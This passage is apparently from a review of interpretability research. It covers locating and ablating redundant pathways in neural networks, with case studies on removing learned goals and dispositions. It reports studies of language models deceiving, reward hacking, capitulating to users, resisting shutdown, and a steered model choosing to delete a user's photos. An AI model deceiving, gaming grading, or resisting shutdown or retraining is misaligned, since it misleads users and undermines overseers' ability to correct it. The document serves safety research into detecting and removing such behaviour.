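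The accuracies after these knockouts are more informative for someone who wants to remove the behaviour. Ablating co-ablation's top eight heads alongside the name movers left accuracy at 78 percent, compared with 71 percent when the documented backups were ablated. Ablating the heads it ranked ninth to sixteenth instead left accuracy at 55 percent, close to guessing. Removing the heads whose effects grew most therefore did less to stop the behaviour than removing lower-ranked heads.

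Ablating the eight heads chosen by corrected gradients reduced accuracy to 18 percent, far below chance, so the edited model still distinguished the names but usually chose the wrong one. This edit also changed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as co-ablation did.

### Beyond the name movers

No other circuit has a comparable list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure how much each head contributes to repair in other cases. They removed four kinds of head in turn, using three prompt formats for each, and checked whether heads with higher co-ablation scores also contributed more repair on new prompts. The rank correlation averaged 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so the relationship is probably real, but weak.

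Even for the name movers, the correlation was only 0.204. This is consistent with the ROC-AUC of 0.941, which measures only whether eight particular heads rank near the top. The correlation covers every candidate head, and most of them probably repair very little, so much of their order may be noise. Still, a head's co-ablation score is a poor predictor of how much of the repair it provides.

Co-ablation beat random selection in all eight newer models, but this looks less impressive next to the results of the other methods. Averaged across model families, removing the heads that co-ablation chose did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, while removing those chosen by corrected gradients in the intact model did 6.9 times as much. Single ablation did better than co-ablation in three of the eight models, including Llama 3.1. If the extra heads were already active in the intact model,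 co-ablation had few dormant heads to find.

### Searching with noising and denoising together

When redundant components are already active, a researcher can look for them without knowing any of the circuit in advance. The combined search of Chen and colleagues tests each connection between components by both noising and denoising. It looks for the circuit $C$ that minimises

$$D(\text{model}, C \text{ on clean prompts}) + D(\text{model}, C \text{ on corrupted prompts})$$

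for a fixed number of connections, where $D$ is the distance between two output distributions. The first term favours connections the behaviour needs, and the second favours those that can produce it alone.

The second term matters because a search that uses noising can miss some or all of a set of interchangeable connections. A greedy search, which tests connections one at a time, keeps only the one it tests last. A search that learns which connections to keep may settle on a different one depending on its random starting values. A search that ranks connections by gradient can miss all of them, because changing any one slightly has no effect.

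To measure this arbitrariness, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. On the name task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs found by noising alone differed on about 90 more connections than pairs found by the combined search when the search was learned, 22 more when it was greedy and 5 more when it was gradient-based. At least some of the disagreement between runs therefore came from redundancy that noising had only partly captured.

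The combined search roughly doubles the work, but testing combinations of connections would take far more. The circuits it finds reproduce the model's normal behaviour no better than the old ones, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes its advantage hard to demonstrate. The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections also vary with the search method. A greedy search finds roughly equal numbers of each, while the learned search finds far more ADDER connections. Because the labels depend partly on the method, they aren't a reliable guide to the model's structure for someone editing it.

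Denoising is also a weak test for dormant backups. It copies a component's output from a clean run, in which the main pathway is working and the backup is inactive, so there may be nothing useful to copy. Denoising does detect the name task's backups, because they were already contributing before any ablation.

### Correcting the gradients

Large models have too many components to ablate one at a time. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing every one of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

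$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is a component's activation and $L$ is a measure of the behaviour. The formula assumes that large changes to $n$ affect the output at the same rate as tiny ones. Kramár and colleagues found that this assumption can hide important components in two situations.

One is saturation. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small adjustment barely changes anything, even though swapping in the corrupted value would redirect its attention completely. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them corrects this.

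The other problem is cancellation. A component may push the answer up directly while later layers respond by pushing it down. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either can make the component look irrelevant. To correct for this, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time, which amounts to holding that layer at its intact output, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. It mostly helps on individual prompts, because the cancellations tend to differ between prompts and average out over many of them.

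Both corrections aim to predict the effect of a single ablation more accurately, so if a backup completely hides a component's role, even a perfect prediction would be zero. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect that blocking one layer at a time will reveal some of what later layers were offsetting.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, try to estimate the combined effect of several changes made at once. They describe a kind of self-repair within a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that hold the same information. If a researcher suppresses its attention to the first token, that attention shifts to the second, because attention weights always sum to 1, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if the researcher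 suppresses attention to both tokens.

The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If $a_j$ is the head's raw attention score for token $j$, $s_j$ is the resulting weight, and $g_j$ is how strongly the model's output depends on that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all the tokens that receive attention are equally useful, every $g_j - g_k$ is zero. The gradient is then also zero, no matter how important the head's attention to those tokens is. Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights during the backward pass, which brings less useful tokens into the sum and keeps it from being zero. They also hold the normalisation divisor fixed and correct for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

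On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the circuits preserve performance, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task. The two were about equal on the benchmark's other measure. The attention correction probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement, because in a related test of which input words mattered, leaving it out usually did less harm than leaving out either of the other two corrections.

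The method assumes that all the interacting attention scores would change together, which Edin and colleagues call naive. An edit that changes only one score has that score's smaller, individual effect. The joint estimate could therefore help an editor choose what to change, but not predict the effect of a partial edit.

### Communities read from the weights

A dormant backup still has weights, so in principle a researcher could find it without running the model at all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of components by how well the directions that one writes to the residual stream match the directions that the other reads:

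$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

$W$ is the first component's write matrix, $R$ is the second's read matrix, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads stood out from similar connections. A standard clustering algorithm divided the heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers.

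Wang gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages removed 60.8 percent of this improvement. Doing the same to the whole community removed 94.7 percent, while doing it to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9 percent.

Wang attributes the difference between 60.8 and 94.7 percent to redundant heads that do little individually. Some of it could instead come from heads that pass information to the induction heads, as earlier steps in the same pathway. Removing the community stops the copying in either case. But the community makes up a fifth of the model's heads and includes two name movers, so the edit is far from specific to one skill.

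The map doesn't show what a community does, either. Wang chose this community because it contained heads whose function was already known. A researcher who didn't already know a component of the drive would have to ablate each community and test for the drive's effects, and the relevant heads might be spread across several communities.

Wang also used the map to find two directions in the residual stream that copying depends on. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 percent of the copying ability in six models, including 89.5 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Every pathway that uses these directions loses them at once, so researchers don't have to find each head. But the deletion also cut the probability that the Pythia model typically gave to the correct next token in ordinary text by a factor of more than 5,000. In GPT-2 small the factor was about five, which is still severe.

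### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a careful search may not find the only circuit for a behaviour, because several different circuits can reproduce it equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran a greedy search three times for each condition. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which might suggest that the models handle them differently.

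But a circuit extracted from one kind of token usually worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches under the same condition also found different connections that did the same job. Makou and colleagues conclude that each search finds one of a set of interchangeable circuits. Their tests can detect separate circuits, since they found a difference in small models trained to use separate components for two rules.

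Some researchers recommend repeating the search for the connections behind a behaviour and keeping those that appear in most runs. This makes sense for explaining the behaviour, but it could mislead someone trying to remove it. If two connections are interchangeable and each appears in half the runs, a majority rule may discard both. Someone editing the model should probably start with every connection that appears in any run, then check which ones matter once the others are gone.

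A circuit that seems complete when tested may still rely on pathways missing from its map. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including ones the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

### When to stop searching

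Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical way to check whether a search has missed a component with a large effect. They repeatedly corrupt random subsets of components and, for each component, compare the average result when the subset included it with the average when it didn't. They then use the spread of the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component outside their top-ranked list. The limit tightens with more samples.

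The calculation assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up, but they don't when there are backups. Suppose a backup matters only after three other heads have been ablated, and each component has a one in ten chance of being in a subset. All three heads are ablated together in one subset in a thousand, so a backup that contributes 1 logit would have an average measured effect of 0.001 logits. A researcher could improve the test by ablating every known pathway first and sampling from what remains. The limit would then apply to the edited model, though still only on the kinds of prompt sampled.

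The researcher can also repeat co-ablation, adding each new group of backups to $S$ before the next round. The researcher can't decide when to stop from the scores alone, because two backups that can each compensate for the loss of the other both score zero. If no component's effect has grown but the behaviour persists, the researcher should suspect such a pair and ablate the remaining candidates in groups.

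The strongest reason to stop searching would be that, on new prompts, the behaviour has fallen to the level expected of a model without the relevant information, and further random ablations don't bring it back. On the name task that level is 50 percent accuracy, and the 18 percent result shows why a lower score isn't success. Few drives have such a clear baseline. The self-preservation test in which a model plays both the deployed system and its replacement comes close, because an unbiased model should make the same recommendation in either role, but even a perfect result would cover only decisions about replacement.

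## Attempts to locate and remove goals and dispositions

Researchers developed most of these methods on skills with a known right answer, such as choosing between the names Mary and John. Goals and dispositions are harder to test because nobody starts with a list of the components that produce them. If a goal or disposition survives an ablation, redundancy is only one possible explanation, and searching for backups makes sense only if it is the correct one. The researcher may instead have removed something that the behaviour never depended on, or the test may have been too weak to detect a success, perhaps because the edit left part of its target in place or because the model hardly showed the behaviour before the edit.

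### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

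Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A statistical model using only three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, and the network was generally less likely to go to cheese that was further away. One of the three distances was the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The researchers conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

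These goals fit the definition of a learned drive fairly well, although the network's world is tiny. They come from the weights and affect whole routes through many different mazes.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the grids and found 11 channels in which a patch of high activation follows the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly by tracking the cheese.

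In the other 60 percent of mazes, the action stayed the same even though the channels now held a false location. Redundancy could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that the network was heading for the corner anyway, or that the false location lay in the same direction as the real one.

The result was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Resampling the 11 channels from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for 11 randomly chosen channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is less than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese.

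They also tried to redirect the network. They took the cheese out of the maze, chose a target square and set the matching activation in one channel, number 55, to a high value. The network often went to the target. They scored each attempt by

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. The score is a typical probability per step, so it is much higher than the chance of walking the whole path without a mistake. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If every step had those probabilities, the network would complete a ten-step path without error 1.3 percent of the time with the first edit and 2.6 percent with the second.

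Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. That is plausible, but the edits could have fallen short even if the 11 channels were the only pathway, because they imitated cheese crudely. They raised one activation per channel by a hand-tuned amount, while real cheese may produce a richer pattern across each grid.

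All of these edits redirect a goal without removing the network's tendency to seek it. The experiment closest to a deletion subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with the cheese present and with it absent. In 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though it looks like a successful removal of the drive. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas removing the drive would have to work wherever the cheese was. The subtraction seems to stop the network from detecting cheese at one location, without changing what it does with cheese that it detects. When the network ignored the cheese, it kept moving, often towards the corner, so suppressing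 one goal led it to pursue the other.

The corner goal was harder to suppress. Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for it, and adding that vector sent the network to the corner more often. Subtracting it did not make the network go there less, so a direction that can strengthen a goal isn't necessarily what normally maintains it. The network may have several ways of producing this goal, or it may head for the corner by default, without any signal that a subtraction could remove.

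### Goals in activations and goals in weights

Researchers have also redirected an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to identify what the agent represented about each square of the board. They then added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this changed the agent's behaviour over entire episodes, as one would expect if the agent used those representations to plan.

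The same approach failed on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters. Probes could predict its likely goals from its activations, but probes given only the game state did just as well, so there was no evidence that the activations encoded a goal beyond what the situation already suggested. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions also did not redirect the agent.

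Editing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, and transplanted some of the resulting weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough to make the original do as well as the fine-tuned copy.

The transplants strengthened a behaviour, but this doesn't mean that the agent stores each goal in a small set of weights. Deleting the corresponding weights from the original agent might not remove the behaviour. The researchers think the agent relies on reflexes tied to particular situations, and they found no common mechanism that they could direct at any goal.

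If a drive consists of many such reflexes, an activation edit could fail because there is no central goal signal to remove. The edit would have the wrong target, but the editor would face much the same problem as with redundancy. Several backup heads can do one job on the same prompt, whereas each reflex might handle its own situations, so ablating one would stop the behaviour in only some of them. A goal that the agent represents in a form that linear probes can't read would also fit these results.

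### The pain axis

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open-weight language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They added the direction to see what it produces and removed it to see what is lost. They count grief, humiliation and similar states as pain, and leave open whether models experience anything. Pain is relevant here because in animals it motivates a wide range of behaviour, such as avoidance and escape.

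To find the direction, the researchers averaged each model's activations over sentences describing pain and subtracted the average over control sentences, which covered topics such as fear, anger and neutral events. They then removed the main directions along which the control sentences' activations varied.

Adding the direction made all 25 models respond to neutral prompts with statements of worthlessness and failure. The researchers also gave some models a choice between two buttons. With the direction added, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose a button that would permanently delete the user's poems and family photos over one that did nothing in 75 percent of trials. It did so in 13 percent of trials with a random direction of the same size and never without steering.

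However, the steered model did not behave as if it wanted relief. It pressed a free button that would relieve its pain in 56 percent of trials, down from 86 percent without steering. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it answered with the harmful one to both questions on 52 percent of prompts. The direction may therefore disrupt the model's choices without supplying a motive, which would make it a poor example of a drive.

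To ablate the pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction. They confirmed that the signal along it fell to zero at every layer. They then gave the models 100 conversations of the kinds that had activated the direction most strongly, including ones in which the user insulted the model or rejected its work. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before the ablation.

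An incomplete edit can't explain this result, at least for the method that brought the signal to zero. Tagliabue and colleagues place less weight on some of their other methods, which reduced the signal by only about 40 percent. The main problem is that the models showed no distress before the ablation and mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no feelings. The researchers therefore conclude only that removing the direction doesn't change this particular baseline. The result is not evidence of redundancy, because there was no distress for the ablation to remove.

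The harmful choices could not have served as a test either, because without steering the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 first choices across 140 conversations with hostile users. A strong steering effect can be followed by a null ablation even without hidden backups, since steering adds an unusually strong signal and ablation removes only the signal that is normally there. To make steering work, the researchers injected the vector at a layer where it was about 0.6 times the size of the residual stream. At half the strength they used in the button tests, most choices stayed close to normal.

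The exception was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. After the ablation it sometimes treated hostility as a joke, for example praising the user's humour after the user said the model felt nothing. Tagliabue and colleagues built two versions of the pain direction, one from sentences on a fixed template and one from more natural text. Removing the first led to this response in 6 of 100 conversations, removing the second in 17, and removing both in 26. It never happened in the intact model or after they removed a fear direction, a negative-emotion direction or a random one, so the pain directions did affect how this model interpreted hostility. The joint effect was close to the sum of the separate ones, which gives no sign that either direction was backing up the other.

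### Clarifying questions and capitulation

A better test starts with a tendency that the model shows often. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) found one while comparing how models from six developers respond to requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer.

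Jalal-Kamali split the requests into halves and used one half to find a direction. It was the average activation just before the model asked a question, minus the average just before any other response. On the other half of the requests, every layer's residual stream $h$ then lost its component along that direction $\hat v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Swapping the halves gave a second test. The table shows how many of the 50 requests in each test led to a clarifying question.

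| Intervention | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |
| Fitted direction ablated | 9 | 5 |

Ablating the fitted direction eliminated 57 percent of the clarifying questions in one test and 78 percent in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most replies but barely changed the number of questions, so the effect was specific to the fitted direction. This is good evidence that a single direction can account for most of a response tendency in a fairly large model, but asking for clarification on one type of request is much narrower than a drive.

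Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most, but not all, of the behaviour. The remaining questions could come from another pathway, but the direction was also an imperfect estimate. The two halves produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If both are noisy estimates of one true direction and their errors are independent, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the true direction, and removing the estimate would leave $1 - 0.82 = 18$ percent of the signal along the true one.

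Some of the remaining questions may also have been sensible responses to unclear requests. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the activations of a much smaller Llama model that was given the same prompts but had not written any of the responses. The probe predicted which requests would lead to questions with 72 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. Part of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on the ambiguity of the request, and removing a disposition probably wouldn't change that part.

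Pushing the activations in the opposite direction worked better than ablating the direction. On one half of the requests, the share that led to questions fell from 40 percent to 16, 4 and then 0 percent as Jalal-Kamali increased the strength of the push. However, this adds an opposing signal, much like the negative doses on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. A strong enough push could overwhelm a second pathway without removing it, so a behaviour that disappears under steering may still have all its sources.

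A tendency to give in to users proved harder to remove. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked models trivia questions and then had a simulated user object to the answers. They looked for a direction that separated cases where a model dropped a correct answer for a wrong one from cases where it held firm on the same question. They decided in advance to count a direction as usable if its separation score reached 0.70 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then ablated the directions in three models.

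| Model | Separation score | Change in rate of wrong reversals (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The 4.8-point drop in the first model was about a quarter of its wrong reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that ablation works where the direction separates the cases well. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for the smallest model includes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The contrast with Llama is more convincing because Llama's interval excludes a drop that large.

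About three quarters of the reversals survived the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B. With a score of 0.778, the direction often failed to separate giving in from holding firm, so it probably captured only part of what produces the behaviour. The researchers also searched every attention head for a stronger signal and found no sign that the residual stream was the wrong place to look. Backup pathways may exist, but they aren't needed to explain the result. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether other components contribute more after the ablation, as they have done for the name task.

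### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that one edit can remove much of a broad disposition comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect is useful for testing ablation because it spans many topics and the original model gives almost no such answers.

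*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found that separately fine-tuned models develop nearly the same direction for misalignment, and that ablating it removed much of the misaligned behaviour.

This is evidence that broad dispositions don't always have redundant pathways. A disposition can evidently affect answers on many subjects while depending heavily on one direction. The fine-tuning was short and used narrow data, which may have given the model little opportunity to develop alternative pathways. A drive that training had reinforced for longer and in more settings might have them, but this is a guess.

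Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a similar ablation with only partial success. Nadaf looked for the relevant directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. The main differences formed a subspace, a small set of directions, which was similar for four unrelated topics.

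Removing this subspace from a fine-tuned model as it generated its answers eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 52 percent. Removing a random subspace had no such effect. Nadaf says the measurement can't show whether the remaining misalignment came from other routes or survived because the operation was too weak.

Two differences from Soligo and colleagues' work suggest that redundancy may not be the main reason. Nadaf took the subspace from the original model, so it may not have matched the disposition's form after fine-tuning. The intervention also acted at only 3 of the model's 48 layers, so later layers could have written the signal back. Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question direction at every layer for this reason.

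Nadaf found a much larger effect from removing the same subspace throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. These results make it hard to argue that the subspace was simply the wrong target. They show that the model needed the subspace to acquire the disposition, but not that it needed the subspace to express the disposition later.

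Preventing the disposition also kept the model from learning what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, which was to give bad advice on one subject. Its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention blocked misalignment in particular or the model's ability to portray any bad character. An edit that blocked that broader ability would stop the behaviour by damaging a skill the behaviour depends on.

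Nadaf also tried three permanent edits to the weights of fine-tuned models, and none removed the disposition. One subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight changes that lay in the subspace. That part made up only 0.3 percent of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Another edit stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from writing directly into the subspace.

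To find out whether this last edit had removed the disposition or only hidden it, Nadaf injected the subspace at increasing doses until the misalignment returned. The model needed the same dose as before, though it should have needed a larger one if the edit had removed the mechanism. When Nadaf repeated the original procedure for finding the subspace, about 97 percent of what it found lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. In a single test, a prompt designed to bring out the misalignment also raised the edited model's score past the threshold.

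These edits probably missed their target, so the result is little evidence that the disposition rebuilt itself through hidden pathways. Nadaf found that the directions the edits removed from the weights had only about a chance overlap with the directions in which fine-tuning had installed the disposition. Nadaf also identified a set of weight directions in which the fine-tuning's changes were concentrated, but has not tried deleting those after training.

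### Deception, reward hacking and self-preservation

The choice of target matters when removing a disposition such as deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity when a prompt tells it to deceive with its activity when a scenario gives it an incentive to deceive. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so removing one would leave much of the other in place.

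Luikham steered the model away from deception rather than ablating a direction. A judge model scored responses for deception from 0 to 100 on prompts with an incentive to leave out important information. The average fell from 49.7 to 14.0 with the direction from spontaneous deception and to 17.4 with the one from instructed deception. When the model had made up an answer, steering with these two directions made it honest in 86 and 97 percent of cases. Random directions did the same in 35 percent, so the effect would have seemed larger without that control.

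Directions taken from just before the model began its reply worked best for steering deception, although deception was easier to detect elsewhere. At that point, a probe could barely tell whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously, with an accuracy of 53 percent where chance was 50. Aamir and Bin Adil found the opposite for capitulation, where better separation went with a stronger effect. The studies used different models and interventions, so both findings could be correct, but a researcher can't assume that the direction that best detects a behavior is the one to remove.

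Luikham compared the two deception directions at one layer and found them almost unrelated, although steering with either reduced spontaneous deception. This could mean that the model has more than one route to the behaviour. However, Luikham applied the steering at earlier layers, where the two directions may overlap more.

Labels can also lead researchers to the wrong target. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations into many features, which another model often labels automatically. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which Llama 3.3 70B had a reason to lie about its secret role. Turning down features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop the lies, even at the minimum setting, although the same technique did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

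Redundancy could explain this, since the researchers may have missed other features that also support lying. But a feature labelled as deception may respond to text about deception and have little to do with whether the model deceives. Tagliabue and colleagues had this problem when they shortlisted 110 features from three models and found that none reliably tracked pain. Of seven features whose labels mentioned pain, only one responded to their sentences, and only in one or two comparisons. A search that starts from labels could therefore fail completely even if the behaviour had a single pathway.

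Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, raises a similar concern. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) presents directions for taking illegitimate shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Each correctly sorted all 20 sentence pairs held back for testing. The sentences came from subjects other than programming, so the directions are less likely to have merely picked up features of code. But a direction that distinguishes sentences about shortcuts may not be the one a model uses when it takes a shortcut.

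Researchers don't yet agree on what they would be removing if they ablated self-preservation. *SurvAIval* (2026) defines it as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. This definition works well for measuring behaviour, but an ablation has to target a mechanism. A model might resist shutdown to finish a task, to protect its values or because the scenario resembles a familiar story, and these reasons may involve different mechanisms.

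*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that existing experiments can't distinguish self-preservation as a means to some further goal from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. In one set of tests, some of the 16 models justified their actions by their value to the organisation, and the scenario gave the models no way to preserve their goals except a harmful action.

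Small controlled tests have the same limitation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an attempt to shift a small model's choices between KEEP and STOP in artificial shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. An ablation that eliminated the KEEP choices might remove only a preference for one answer in one format. If a researcher ablated a direction found in shutdown scenarios and the model still resisted retraining, the cause might be a separate drive rather than a backup for the one removed.

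## Editing every pathway at once

Suppose researchers have correctly identified a drive and know that several pathways can carry it. If each pathway can produce the behaviour by itself, an edit must interrupt all of them to remove the drive. Pathways often share components, so one change at a shared point can interrupt several pathways, and the edit doesn't have to touch every component.

### A worked example

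In a hypothetical network, three pathways can each carry a drive to the output. Component A sends a signal to C, B sends a similar signal to C, and D acts on the output without going through C.

| Ablated | Pathways still working | Drive still active? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A–C, B–C, D | Yes |
| A | B–C, D | Yes |
| A and B | D | Yes |
| C | D | Yes |
| C and D | None | No |
| A, B and D | None | No |

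A blocking set is a set of components whose ablation leaves no pathway working. This network has two blocking sets with no unnecessary components. One consists of C and D, and the other of A, B and D. The smaller one is possible because two of the pathways meet at C. If fifty more components also fed the drive through C, ablating C and D would still be enough, and if D acted through C as well, ablating C alone would be enough. A bottleneck like C makes the drive easier to remove, unless other abilities also depend on it. If they depended on it heavily, ablating A, B and D might be the better edit even though it is larger.

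If the network also has a component E that D normally suppresses, a map of the intact network would still show the same three pathways, and ablating C and D would appear to block them all. But ablating D releases E, which starts to carry the drive, so the edit has to cover C, D and E. Researchers therefore need to list the pathways again in the edited network after each edit, until none are left.

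### How hard it is to find a small blocking set

Ablating the whole network stops the drive along with every other behaviour, so the difficulty is finding a blocking set small enough to spare the rest. Standard algorithms would quickly find the smallest set if researchers had a complete diagram in which every unbroken route carried the drive. But whether a route in a neural network carries a behaviour depends on the weights, the input and what the other components are doing.

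Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem for MLPs outside a transformer. In their most basic version, the task is to decide whether zeroing at most a given number of neurons can change one network's output on one input. They proved that this is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

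Finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate is hard even when the network is shallow and only a few neurons are sought. It is also hard under all five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered, so accepting a set close to the smallest doesn't help. The version that covers every possible input, which is closer to what removing a drive requires, is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Finding a small set that includes at least one neuron from every circuit able to produce the behaviour alone is NP-hard too.

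These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the single-input problem into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist. They also found that a related problem becomes manageable when the researcher has a short list of candidate components and wants to know whether any combination of them, up to a given size, can change the output. The time needed grows steeply only with the length of the list. The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small form 2,048 combinations, which a researcher could test exhaustively, whereas all 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³. But this approach would miss any pathway that isn't on the list.

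A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the smallest blocking set is the smallest set containing at least one component from every faithful circuit. In the worked example, the minimal faithful circuits are A with C, B with C, and D alone, so the smallest blocking set is C with D.

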